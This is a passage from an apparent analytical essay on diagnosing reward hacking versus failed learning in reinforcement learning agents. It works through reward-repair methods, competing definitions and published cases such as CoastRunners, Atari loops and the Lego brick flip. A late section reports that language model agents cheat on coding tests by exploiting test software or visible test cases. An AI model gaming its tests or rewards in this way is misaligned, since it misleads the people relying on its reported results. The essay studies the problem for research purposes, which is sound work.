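where C(π) is how often the policy π causes an unwanted event and c is the limit. A common method trains the agent on J − λC, raising λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. The junction reward discussed earlier fixed the crash penalty at 10, which made one crash per five successful crossings acceptable. With a constraint, the designer would choose the crash rate and the algorithm would search for the penalty. The agent may still fail to learn a policy that meets the limit, and the constraint covers only events that the program can detect.

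People can also repair a reward by comparing examples of behaviour. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the written reward and learn a correction g to add to it at each step. In every round they train a policy on the current reward, pair its episodes with episodes from a reference policy, and collect a preference for each pair. They train g to stay close to zero for both episodes if the written reward already ranks the pair correctly, and otherwise to lower the score of the worse episode without changing that of the better one.

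Sorting the pairs like this amounts to a return comparison. Suppose the reference policy in Jueng's grid walks to the goal, and a person always prefers this to the pit. With the pit at +20, the written reward gives 16.86 for the pit and 6.38 for the goal, so the correction has to take more than 12.2 points off the pit's reward. With the pit at +5, the goal already scores higher, so the correction stays small and the agent keeps walking into the pit. The method is right to leave that reward alone, because the fault is in the learning. (It relaxes this restraint in later rounds, so it might eventually lower the pit's reward anyway.)

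Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld and on Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID and blood glucose tasks. It ended up matching or beating every alternative that had no access to the true reward. One alternative, which trained on the unrepaired reward but penalized the policy for straying from the reference policy, did worse because a policy that has to stay close to a mediocre reference can't improve much. The preferences came from a simulation that used the true reward, and each result averages only three seeds, so repairs based on real people's judgements may work less well.

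### A repair that works for either fault

Resetting the pit's reward to −10 cures the agent at both +5 and +20, so a repair that leaves the reward alone is more informative:

| Change | Result if the pit was at +5 | Result if the pit was at +20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the pit's reward to −10 | The agent reaches the goal | The agent reaches the goal |
| Lower the pit's reward to +5 | Nothing changes | The agent still ends in the pit, but the reward is now sound |
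| Start beside the goal, then move the start back | The agent should reach the goal | The agent should still choose the pit |

The first two rows follow from Jueng's runs at the three pit rewards, and the last from the optimal policies.

The second row shows that a correct repair can also appear to fail. When an engineer cuts the pit's reward from +20 to +5, the goal becomes the best choice again, but the agent's behaviour doesn't change. She has fixed the reward and now has a learning problem, but she might wrongly conclude that the reward was never the cause.

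### Changing the reward to help a weak learner

Even when failed learning causes the misbehavior, an engineer can edit the reward until the agent behaves. But the new reward may work only with that learner, just as Klassen's fixed bonus was harmless only at the lower discount factor.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 practitioners about the last reward they had designed. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. Thirteen had changed the reward to get the agent past a plateau, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason. Only seven had changed the reward to close a loophole. (They could choose more than one answer.)

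Booth and colleagues then studied the problem with a game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. Eating relieves hunger for one step. True success is measured by the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The designer sets a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

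They trained agents on many such rewards, ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores, and repeated this with different learners. If two learners' rankings were unrelated, about half of all pairs of rewards would be in the same order in both.

| Learners compared | Rewards tested | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
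| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO and DDQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

A reward that worked well for one learner was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work well for another. Differences between the learners are not the only explanation. The scores cover all of training, so a reward that leads slowly to a good policy ranks low. Chance differences between runs also weaken the correlations. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so the first row may partly reflect rewards that the change made wrong. The 107 rewards are a cleaner test of the learners because every one of these rewards had the right optimal policy, at least in the easier layouts.

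With the most extreme of these rewards, agents went 232,055 of a possible million steps without hunger when trained with DDQN, and 107 when trained with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, but it had shrunk by roughly half, as one would expect when a case is picked for being extreme.

They also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the game. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the true measure alone, but 97% of participants added shaping.

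Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward with the wrong optimal policy for some positions of the food and water. At least 11 of these rewards were correct when the food and water were close together. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. If the food is nine steps from the water and the agent reaches the food before getting thirsty, it earns 2.7 points on the way, about 10 while eating and −9 on the thirsty walk back, or roughly 0.13 per step. It earns more by staying at the water and drinking, at least 0.18 per step, so the best policy is never to eat. Most participants (83%) chose rewards by asking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

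Booth and colleagues looked for rewards that suited only one learning algorithm. They took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts, then tested all of each person's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22, a reward they had tried but not submitted clearly beat the one they submitted with at least one algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

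The 68% may overstate the problem. A "clear" win meant only four more steps without hunger per episode, and testing about four rewards with three algorithms gives several chances to find such a win. The researchers also didn't rerun each participant's own algorithm and settings, so some of the final rewards may have been poor choices for every learner.

### Letting a language model revise the reward

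Systems such as Eureka use a language model to automate this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods of this kind on 21 simulated robot tasks. These methods mainly change the reward, whether or not it caused the failure.

The researchers also tested 30 variations on the methods, and only four clearly helped. Three concerned the information the system used: a longer history of earlier attempts, summarized feedback, and ranking rewards by task success. The fourth was to evaluate the saved policy with the highest return under the reward it was trained on, instead of the final policy. This recovers good policies that later training spoiled, without changing the reward. Some rewards probably seemed bad because learning was unstable.

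Revising a reward didn't usually bring it closer to the one supplied with the benchmark. The researchers measured the difference with a distance called EPIC, which is 0 for rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. They tested four methods on ten robot-arm tasks. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. The distance was also almost unrelated to the trained policies' scores.

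So the search found better policies without recovering the benchmark's reward, as one would expect if it was fitting rewards to the learner. But the researchers measured the distance only on states that a competent policy visits, so the result provides little evidence about exploits in other states.

The choice of learner also affected the comparison. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers used PPO with default settings because a stronger learner solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. One reward may therefore have been "better" than another on these tasks largely because it helped a weak learner more.

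Even a benchmark's reward can be a poor measure of success. Of 67 policies for walking and crawling humanoid robots, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's target, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. This doesn't quite show that the reward is misspecified, because a normal walk might score higher. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A repair tested only against such a score could look successful and still be dangerous.

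### The objection that a good reward depends on the learner

Some researchers would say that changing the reward to suit a weak learner is not a mistake at all. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start from the idea that a designer cares about how an agent behaves over its lifetime. They call the measure of this its fitness, F. The agent has a particular learning algorithm and a limited time to learn, so the designer should choose whichever reward leads that agent to the highest fitness:

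R* = the reward R that maximizes the average of F(behaviour of agent A when it learns from R)

The formula includes the agent A, so a different agent may need a different reward. On this view, a reward can only be right or wrong for a particular agent.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on the original version of Hungry Thirsty. Fitness counted only the steps on which the agent wasn't hungry, but rewards based on fitness alone did relatively poorly. The best of the 3,240 rewards they searched gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one also penalized thirst in some way, even though drinking adds nothing to fitness directly. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, agents drank so much that they ate too little.

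The +5 grid is an even simpler example of a false reward serving the designer better than her true one. Suppose she really does value the pit at +5. Agents trained on her true reward end in the pit and earn 4.00, while agents trained with the pit at −10 reach the goal, which earns 6.38 by her true reward.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, show that this advantage can disappear when the agent becomes more capable. In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. It plans a fixed number of steps ahead and then takes the best first step. The designer's objective gives 1 point per worm. A bird that looks three steps ahead sees no difference between its options when the worm is farther away, so it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently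 in the same place:

bonus = weight × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. If the weight is 1, the bird earns 0.5 for repeating an action after two steps and 0.9 after ten. This makes it search more systematically. With the best weights, the bonus let some birds do at least as well as birds that planned two steps farther ahead without it. But a bird that planned eight steps ahead could always find the worm, and for that bird no change to the reward could improve on the designer's objective.

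In a second experiment, the bird couldn't see a worm until reaching it. Birds trained on the objective alone ate about 0.009 worms per 1,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate 6. Birds trained with the bonus as well ate 75, and an agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate 115.

Designers can respond to the objection by keeping two reward functions, an objective that describes what they want and a training reward that helps a particular agent achieve it. Sorg and colleagues make this separation themselves, and so do Bratman, Singh and colleagues in *Strong Mitigation*. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm.

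The designer can then ignore the learner when checking whether the objective ranks behaviours correctly. Singh and colleagues are right that the usefulness of the training reward depends on the learner. But they need a fixed measure of fitness to identify the best reward, so their argument can't show that the objective depends on the learner too.

The two faults also remain distinct, because the training reward still has an optimal policy and the designer can still ask whether she would want it. If she wouldn't, the reward may be useful while the agent is too weak to find that policy, but she has to recheck the reward whenever the learning improves.

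It is unclear how often a new learner needs a new training reward. In Booth and colleagues' experiments, the rankings of rewards hardly carried over from one learner to another. But when Sorg and colleagues trained agents to swing up a two-part arm, the best reward they found was nearly the same at every level of detail in the agent's value estimates. This altered reward beat the plain objective at all but the coarsest level.

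### Testing again after a repair

After a repair, it makes sense to start with the tests that need the least training.

The engineer should first repeat the reward calculations for loops, early endings and imagined episodes, because an edit can create a new loophole. If she keeps a separate objective, she should check that too, and make sure that nobody changed it to match the agent's behaviour. Lowering the pit's reward from +20 to +5 passes this step, because the goal is then the best choice.

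The engineer should next repeat the return comparison, scoring the old, new and intended behaviours under the current reward. After the change from +20 to +5, the comparison shows that the remaining fault is in the learning, so she should now improve exploration and leave the reward alone. If she has repaired only the learning, the agent's return should have risen under the same reward.

If the agent passes, the engineer can train it again with new seeds. These should not be the seeds she used to choose the repair, because a repair that wins on a few runs may have been lucky. The number of clean runs limits how confident she can be:

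| New runs, all without the unwanted behaviour | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

Some of these runs should last longer than the original training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards and found that the repairs still worked with new seeds. Longer training gave equal or better results in the traffic and COVID tasks, but performance eventually got worse in the blood glucose task. When that happens, plotting the return under the repaired reward alongside true performance can help show whether the reward is still flawed or the learning has become unstable.

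The last test is to train with a second algorithm, preferably one that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If the unwanted behaviour reappears, the engineer can again compare its return with that of the intended behaviour. If the intended behaviour still earns clearly more, the second algorithm has failed to learn it, and the repaired reward may work only with the first. If the unwanted behaviour earns at least as much, the second algorithm has exposed a flaw that the first one didn't, and the reward needs another repair.

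## How published cases of reward hacking were labelled

People who read about a misbehaving agent can rarely run the tests described so far. They have a description, perhaps a video, and a label, usually "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Researchers define these labels differently, and some definitions also cover agents that failed to learn, even though both labels suggest that the reward was at fault.

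### Four definitions

Amodei and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when the designer's objective has an "easy" solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They treat this as one way of choosing a wrong objective, and they classify failures under a correct objective separately. If an agent could have earned more reward by doing what the designer wanted, it has not maximized the objective, so its behavior isn't reward hacking by this definition.

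In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This is clear for a yes-or-no objective, such as passing a test. But a reward is a number to maximize, and the definition leaves open how much reward an agent must collect to "satisfy" the objective. The authors attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. That rules out failed learning, but it assumes the cause of the behaviour, which an investigation would have to establish.

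Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that applies to a pair of reward functions. A written reward and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_written(π) < J_written(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Neither policy has to be optimal or intended. In their example, a designer values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the written reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although the designer would prefer the two clean rooms. If the written reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the designer, so the pair of rewards is not hackable. But a robot can still earn the maximum while leaving the kitchen dirty, so this reward is misspecified by the definition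 used here, which counts ties.

Skalse and colleagues did not require an optimal policy in their definition of reward hacking, because trained agents often settle on poor ones. They point out that some well-known examples of reward hacking are not optimal under the written reward. The drawback is that nearly every imperfect reward is hackable under this definition. They prove that if the agent may choose its actions at random, the only exceptions are constant rewards and rewards that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

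Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The written reward must correlate positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, which excludes absurd rewards such as the true reward with its sign flipped. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the written reward earns less true reward than the base policy. They call the written reward "hackable" only if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use only this last condition when they prove that their repaired rewards are not hackable.

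| Definition | Must the behaviour earn more written reward than the intended behaviour? | Does an agent stuck in a poor loop qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | At least as much, because it maximizes the objective | No |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Not stated | Unclear |
| Skalse and colleagues | No, only more than some policy that the designer prefers | It can |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | No | Yes, if its true reward is below the base policy's |

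The differences matter even in Jueng's grid. Suppose the true reward is the default, which gives −10 for a pit, and the base policy walks straight to the goal nine times in ten and otherwise straight into the nearest pit. Its average true return is 4.86. Under this policy, the written reward correlates positively with the true reward whether it gives +5 or +20 for a pit. In both cases the trained agent ends in the pit, with a true return of −8.86.

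Both agents are therefore reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Both rewards are also hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because they favour the pit over wandering. But at +5 the optimal policy is to walk to the goal, so Amodei and colleagues' definition excludes that case. The reading of the +5 result that Jueng came to regard as mistaken would have been correct under two of the four definitions.

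Someone also has to decide which reward is the true one. In Pan and colleagues' blood glucose task, the written reward covered the patient's health, and the true reward also took account of the cost of treatment. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, health was the true reward, and the written reward prioritised cutting the cost of insulin. Both papers call the task an example of reward hacking, but an agent that spends freely to keep the patient healthy would be misbehaving only in Pan and colleagues' version.

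### The boat that outscored people

The best-known case, and one of the best supported, comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives players points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, even though it kept catching fire and crashing into other boats.

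OpenAI reports that the agent scored more by circling than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way, which was the intended behaviour. The reward is therefore misspecified. The agent's average score was also about 20% higher than that of human players, but this is weaker evidence because the players may have been trying to win the race rather than collect points.

Circling scores more than a normal finish could, so the best policy under this reward is not a normal race, even if another strategy scores higher still. However, the post doesn't give the discount, the time limit or any rescaling of the score, and a large enough change in one of these could alter the ranking of circling and a normal finish.

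Retellings of a case can change details that matter for the repair. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, and an engineer who read only that might remove them. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score. The agent needed a reward for finishing, and removing the points would have left it with little or nothing to learn from.

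### Loops in Atari games

Pan and colleagues' list of earlier examples of reward hacking includes several Atari games in which the agent "loops in a sub-optimal trajectory" that repeatedly gives a small reward. If the loop is sub-optimal under the reward the agent trained on, the agent has failed to learn, which doesn't fit the label of reward hacking.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained Rainbow and an improved version of it on 61 games and compared the scores with human world records, which were available for 58. In half of those 58 games, the improved agent got no more than about 3% of the way from random play to the record. They suggest four reasons for this, one of which is that the agent gets into loops where it collects the same reward repeatedly. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear whenever the player changes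 level, and the agent learned to collect the same bonus until time ran out. They saw similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

Much higher scores were possible. The record for Bank Heist is 82,058 points, and even the beginner whom researchers often use for comparison scored 753. But the agents trained on rewards that the program had clipped to between −1 and 1, not on the game's score, so a large bonus was worth no more to them than a small one.

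Clipping can reverse the diagnosis. Suppose a loop collects a 10-point bonus every 20 steps, while robbing banks earns 50 points every 40 steps:

| Behaviour | Game score per step | Clipped reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the loop | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Rob banks | 1.25 | 0.025 |

An agent that prefers the loop is doing the best it can under the clipped reward, though it looks as if it has failed to learn. Toromanoff and colleagues describe a real example in Bowling. Ten strikes in a row lead to a single reward of 300 points, which the program clips to 1, so the agent earns more reward by knocking the pins down one at a time and learns to avoid strikes.

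The time limit may also have favoured loops. An episode could last up to 100 hours, and the program stopped it early only after five minutes without a reward. An agent in a safe loop could keep collecting rewards, while one that played normally risked losing its lives.

We therefore can't tell from the published scores whether the loops come from clipping or from failed learning. For Kangaroo, Toromanoff and colleagues suggest that the agent explores too little to reach the next level, and that clipping may make this worse. To find out, someone could replay a good human game, add up the clipped rewards using the agent's discount, and compare the total with the loop's. For Elevator Action, someone would first have to record a human game, because their data include neither a human score nor a record score for it.

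### The flipped Lego brick

Krakovna and colleagues' main example is a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and flipped the red brick over instead. They wrote that the agent was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face. A reader on the forum LessWrong wondered why the robot didn't put the red brick upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised that face further. Krakovna replied that their post was misleading. The agent had received a fixed shaping reward for grasping whenever the bottom face was more than 3 centimetres high, so raising it further added no reward.

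We can estimate the returns from the original paper, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). The arm received 0.25 points per step for a grasped brick and 1 point per step for stacked bricks, in episodes of 150 steps. A flip that counted as a grasp throughout would earn at most 37.5 points, while policies that reliably stacked the bricks earned more than 100. One version of the reward gave up to 0.5 points per step for bringing a grasped brick close to the other, but a flipped brick would still earn at most 75.

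By these figures, the reward favoured stacking and the agent had failed to learn it. Runs with different starting positions also support this. With only the grasping and stacking rewards, agents that always started with both bricks on the table learned to grasp but not to stack. When some episodes started with one brick already in the gripper, some agents learned the whole task with the same rewards.

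Popov and colleagues mention the flip as a problem they met while designing the reward, caused by a wrong reference point on the brick, but they don't specify which version of the reward the agent was using. They also trained agents on grasping alone. For such an agent, a flip that counted as a grasp would earn as much as a real one, so the reward would be misspecified. The reference point needed fixing in any case, but whether it made flipping the best policy depends on the version.

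In another example from Popov and colleagues, which is easier to diagnose, the agent held on to the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose the agent loses 0.25 points per step for five steps after letting go, or 1.25 in total, and stacking then earns 0.75 more per step than holding. Two steps of stacking make up the loss, so an agent that never lets go has failed to learn, although they list this case among the difficulties of reward design.

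### Cases without returns

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them new and first-hand. It defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. This definition doesn't require a comparison with the intended behaviour, and many of the accounts don't include one.

In the dungeon game NetHack, the player's goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for this alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Dharna and colleagues write that these agents successfully optimized the score, but they don't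 report a score for agents that went deeper. If going deeper would have scored more, the agents had failed to learn to do so. To test this, it would be better to compare their scores with the best a similar agent could get by descending than with the score of a perfect game, which no agent of the time could be expected to play.

In a set of StarCraft II battles, agents received reward for damaging the enemy's hit points or shields. Some enemy units can regenerate their shields. The agents learned to let these shields regenerate and then damage them again instead of killing the units.

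Dharna and colleagues don't report returns here either, but the diagnosis is fairly safe given the rules. Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and each point of damage earns 1 point. Killing it at once earns 150, while letting its shield recover fully three times before killing it earns 300. Unless waiting is dangerous or future rewards are heavily discounted, the agents get a higher return by waiting.

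The third case is an agent that learned to play Pokémon Red with a reward for seeing new screens. The programmer, Whidden, hoped this would make it explore. It stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden says it stayed because this was much easier than travelling to the next town, but the easier behaviour doesn't always bring more reward. The program stored each new screen and didn't reward close matches, so new screens in one place might eventually have become scarce. Without the total rewards for a long stay and a long journey, it isn't clear which was larger.

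Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. This doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or learning had failed, since changing the reward can fix the behaviour in either case. Starting some episodes in the next town, with the reward unchanged, would have been more informative.

The collection also separates flawed rewards from flawed environments, partly according to how the researchers fixed the problem. In another StarCraft experiment, agents ran outside the area where they had control, and the game's own program took over and fought well for them. Dharna and colleagues class this as an environmental weakness because the researchers changed the boundary, but say they would have classed it as exploiting the reward if the researchers had added a penalty instead. The agents would have behaved the same way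 in both cases, so the category is a poor guide to the cause.

This case also shows why it makes sense to count exploits that earn only as much reward as the intended behaviour. If the reward is for winning, a win by the game's program earns the same as a win by the agents. A definition that required the exploit to earn strictly more would exclude this case and Boat Race, one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds.

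### Language models that cheat on tests

The most discussed cases today involve language model agents that cheat on their tasks. In June 2025, METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, reported that some models had exploited the test software or the visible test cases instead of doing the intended work. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, caution that such reports give examples from particular tasks and set-ups and don't show how often models cheat in general.

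An outside tester might find, for example, that one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 60% on the same tasks. These figures would help people decide whether to trust either model with a task, but they wouldn't show why the models cheat.

An outsider can see that a cheating answer passes the test, which shows that the test's scoring can be exploited. But the model learned its behaviour from other rewards, during training inside the company.

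Suppose a company gives 1 point in training for a solution that passes its tests. A model can solve 40% of the tasks honestly, and cheating passes 90% of the time. The company also runs a check that catches some cheats and gives them nothing:

| Share of cheats caught in training | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for honest work | Cause if the model cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.40 | The reward is misspecified |
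| 60% | 0.36 | 0.40 | The learning failed |

An outsider who knows neither the reward nor the share of cheats caught can't tell these cases apart. It is also possible that the training tasks offered no way to cheat, and the model is generalizing badly from a reward that was sound on those tasks. Or the model may have learned to cheat from its pretraining text, or misunderstood what the instructions allowed.

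A low rate of reward hacking is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from a good reward or from a bad one whose loopholes the model hasn't yet found. A gap between two models, such as 1% against 60%, isn't enough to identify the cause either, because the models may differ in size, data and training as well as reward.

Ulurmak and Kurban argue similarly that, for failures of measurement in general, symptoms alone don't identify the mechanism. Outsiders can narrow the possibilities by changing the instructions or the difficulty of the task and measuring the rate again. But the company could answer the main question more directly, without further training, by collecting cheating and honest answers to each of a set of its own training tasks and scoring them all with the reward it used.

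### Why the diagnosis affects forecasts

Many researchers expect reward hacking to get worse as AI improves. Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so correct specification matters more as algorithms improve. Pan and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more pronounced without countermeasures.

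Better optimization tends to move an agent toward the unwanted policy when the reward is wrong, but it should eventually help when the agent has merely failed to learn. Toromanoff and colleagues' results on Asteroids are a simple example. Their improved agent learned to keep playing indefinitely in all five runs, and Rainbow in none, although both trained on the same clipped rewards.

A case therefore supports the forecast only if the reward favours the unwanted behaviour, as it does in CoastRunners. If the Lego robot trained on the published stacking reward, its flipping the brick is evidence for the opposite prediction, because a better learner would have stacked the bricks, as Popov and colleagues' later agents did.

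The existing collections can't show how common each kind of failure is. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020, but people send in behaviour that is surprising or funny. An agent that circles in a burning boat is more likely to be submitted than one that stands still because it never found the goal.

A reward can still be wrong when an agent's misbehaviour is diagnosed as failed learning, and better optimization may expose the problem. Skalse and colleagues cite the running robot HalfCheetah, which learned to cartwheel after researchers improved the optimization. It outperformed all earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator, which nobody would have predicted from watching those agents.

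### The view that the cause doesn't matter

Someone hurt by a badly behaved machine has little reason to care whether its reward or its learning was at fault. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition fits this view. They argue that if the trained policy earns less true reward than the base policy, the designer may be better off using the base policy, whatever went wrong. Skalse and colleagues add that designers can't count on an agent to find the optimal policy, so a definition that considers only optimal policies would miss many real failures.

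There are also safeguards that work without a diagnosis. Laidlaw and colleagues penalized agents for visiting situations that the base policy seldom visits. They tested this on Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID and blood glucose tasks, among others. These are the median true rewards for two of the tasks, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID restrictions |
|---|---|---|
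| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Written reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Written reward with the best penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 |

The penalty prevented the disaster in both tasks. An engineer who had used it from the start might never have needed to know whether the cause was a wrong reward or failed learning.

This view seems right for deciding whether to use a particular agent. The true reward is what counts, and a label that excluded harmful agents because they were poor optimizers would be misleading. But the designer usually also wants to improve on the base policy. In the COVID task, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the improvement from training on the true reward. To gain the rest, she would have to fix the reward, and she would have no reason to try if she thought the learning was at fault. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true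 reward to choose the strength of the penalty, and a designer normally can't measure the true reward so easily.

Another of their tasks shows how a learning failure can go unnoticed. A robot waters tomatoes in a gridworld, and the written reward is flawed because it also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. An agent trained on the true reward was supposed to set the upper limit, and it scored 8.54. But the best agent trained on the flawed reward with a penalty scored 9.17 on the same measure. The agent with the true reward had therefore failed to learn the best available policy.

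The two positions are compatible if a report describes the harm and the cause separately. Finding that the agent did worse than a human driver by the designer's measure is enough to keep it off the road. The engineer also needs to know whether the reward favoured that behaviour before choosing a repair or predicting what a stronger agent would do.

### What a case report should contain

Most of the missing evidence in these cases would have taken a few lines to write down.

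| Information | Case that shows why it matters |
|---|---|
| The reward as the agent received it, with any clipping, the discount and the time limit | Game scores can't show whether the Atari loops were optimal |
| The returns of the observed behaviour and of the best intended behaviour, with the number of episodes | There is no score for NetHack agents that went deeper |
| The source of the intended behaviour, and whether the agent could have copied it | Human players of CoastRunners may not have been trying to score points |
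| The version of the reward that produced the behaviour | The Lego flip has a different diagnosis under different versions |
| What the designer wanted, and how she measured it | Two papers treat opposite sides of the blood glucose task as the true reward |
| Each repair, and whether it changed the reward | The repair in Pokémon would have worked for either fault |

The report should also give the number of runs and how many showed the behaviour, since a memorable video may come from one unusual run. If the agent is a language model, it helps to include its instructions and to state whether the returns come from the training reward or from a later test.

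When nobody can recover the returns, "unintended behaviour, cause unknown" is a more accurate label than "reward hacking". Dharna and colleagues invite researchers to add cases to a public collection. A form with these entries would make later cases easier to compare.

A complete report on Jueng's agent could be as short as this: "A pit was worth +5, the goal +10 and every other step −0.1, with a discount of 0.95. The agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs. Value iteration gives a maximum return of 6.38, which the agent would get by walking to the goal. Walking to the nearest pit returns 4.00, so the learning failed."
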